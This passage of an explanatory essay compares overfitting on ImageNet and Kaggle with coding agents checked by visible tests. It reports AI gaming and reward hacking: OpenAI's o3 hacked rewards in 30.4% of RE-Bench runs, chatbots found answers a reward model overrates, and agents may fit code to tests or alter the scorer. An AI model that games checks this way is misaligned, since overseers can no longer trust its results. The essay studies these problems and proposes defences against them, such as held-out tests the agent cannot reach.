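Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test when they used the images that labellers had most often matched to their category, and about 12 points lower when they chose images to match the original test's selection rate. They could not rule out that reuse had made every classifier lose the same number of points, because such a loss would change neither the ranking nor the slope.

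If an agent's code passes an online shop's tests but fails on live orders, the agent may have fitted the code to the tests, or live orders may be harder, with partial deliveries and old discount codes that no test includes. Hiding the tests from the agent would help only with the first problem.

### Thousands of entries on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. Entrants submit predictions for a whole test set without seeing the answers. During the competition, Kaggle publishes each entry's score on one part of the set, and at the end it ranks entrants on the other part. The split is usually random, so the two parts should be equally difficult.

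*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. Of these, 34 used plain accuracy, and the largest of the 34 had more than 35,000 entries. In all but one of the 34, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. In the exception, the data had not been split randomly. Among the best tenth of entries, where tuning should do the most damage, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point. A more sensitive statistical test found larger differences than chance would explain, especially among these top entries, so a small amount of overfitting probably occurred.

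Entrants can still overfit if they tune their entries to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth, having adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally still move together, though both can vary considerably.

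Large test sets explain part of this stability. Suppose 1,000 classifiers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 examples, the luckiest will score about 81.3%. On 90 examples, the size of one competition's public test set, the luckiest will score about 92%. On three examples, about half of the classifiers will get a perfect score. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, but call for broader research before anyone treats that as a rule.

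### Which of these protections a coding agent's checks have

ImageNet and Kaggle differ from a coding agent's usual loop in several ways:

| | ImageNet | Kaggle | Coding agent with visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author can see the right answers | Yes | No | Usually |
| Limit on attempts | None, but each new model takes training | Yes | Often none |
| Author can change the scorer | No | No | Often |
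| Number of test cases | Thousands | Usually thousands | Often few per change |

Hidden answers can't fully explain the stability, because most ImageNet researchers developed their classifiers on the same labelled images they used to report results. It is also uncertain how much limiting attempts matters. Kaggle restricts how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores, according to *The Ladder* (2015). Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limits on reuse make results more reliable, but their data can't settle this because they only cover competitions with Kaggle's limits in place. Recht and colleagues suggest that the stability may also arise because the usual training methods produce fairly similar classifiers, so there are few flukes to select.

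There is clearer evidence for the role of access to the scorer. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis in which OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, another set of tasks. RE-Bench let the model see how it would be scored, which may partly explain the difference. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

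Protecting the scorer from tampering isn't enough. The chatbots in Gao and colleagues' experiments couldn't alter the reward model, yet their true reward still fell. A chatbot can write anything, and the reward model can only estimate how good the answer is, so a search that tries enough answers will find some that the reward model badly overrates. An image classifier, by contrast, can only choose a label, which a simple program compares with the right one. This is probably the most important difference between the fields where the drift was large and those where it was small.

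An AI reviewer resembles a reward model because it judges whatever code the agent writes without a right answer to compare it with. A test is closer to Kaggle's scoring, since it compares a result with an expected value, but a test suite for code usually lacks Kaggle's other protections.

A team can add most of these protections by running held-out tests once, on a machine the agent can't reach. Getting thousands of realistic cases is harder. The shop's random test makes 5,000 refund requests, but all from the same narrow range. The shop could get closer to Kaggle's conditions by replaying several thousand past refund requests that its staff have already checked. That would show how well new code handles the requests customers made in the past, but few of them would involve anything the shop has only just started to offer.
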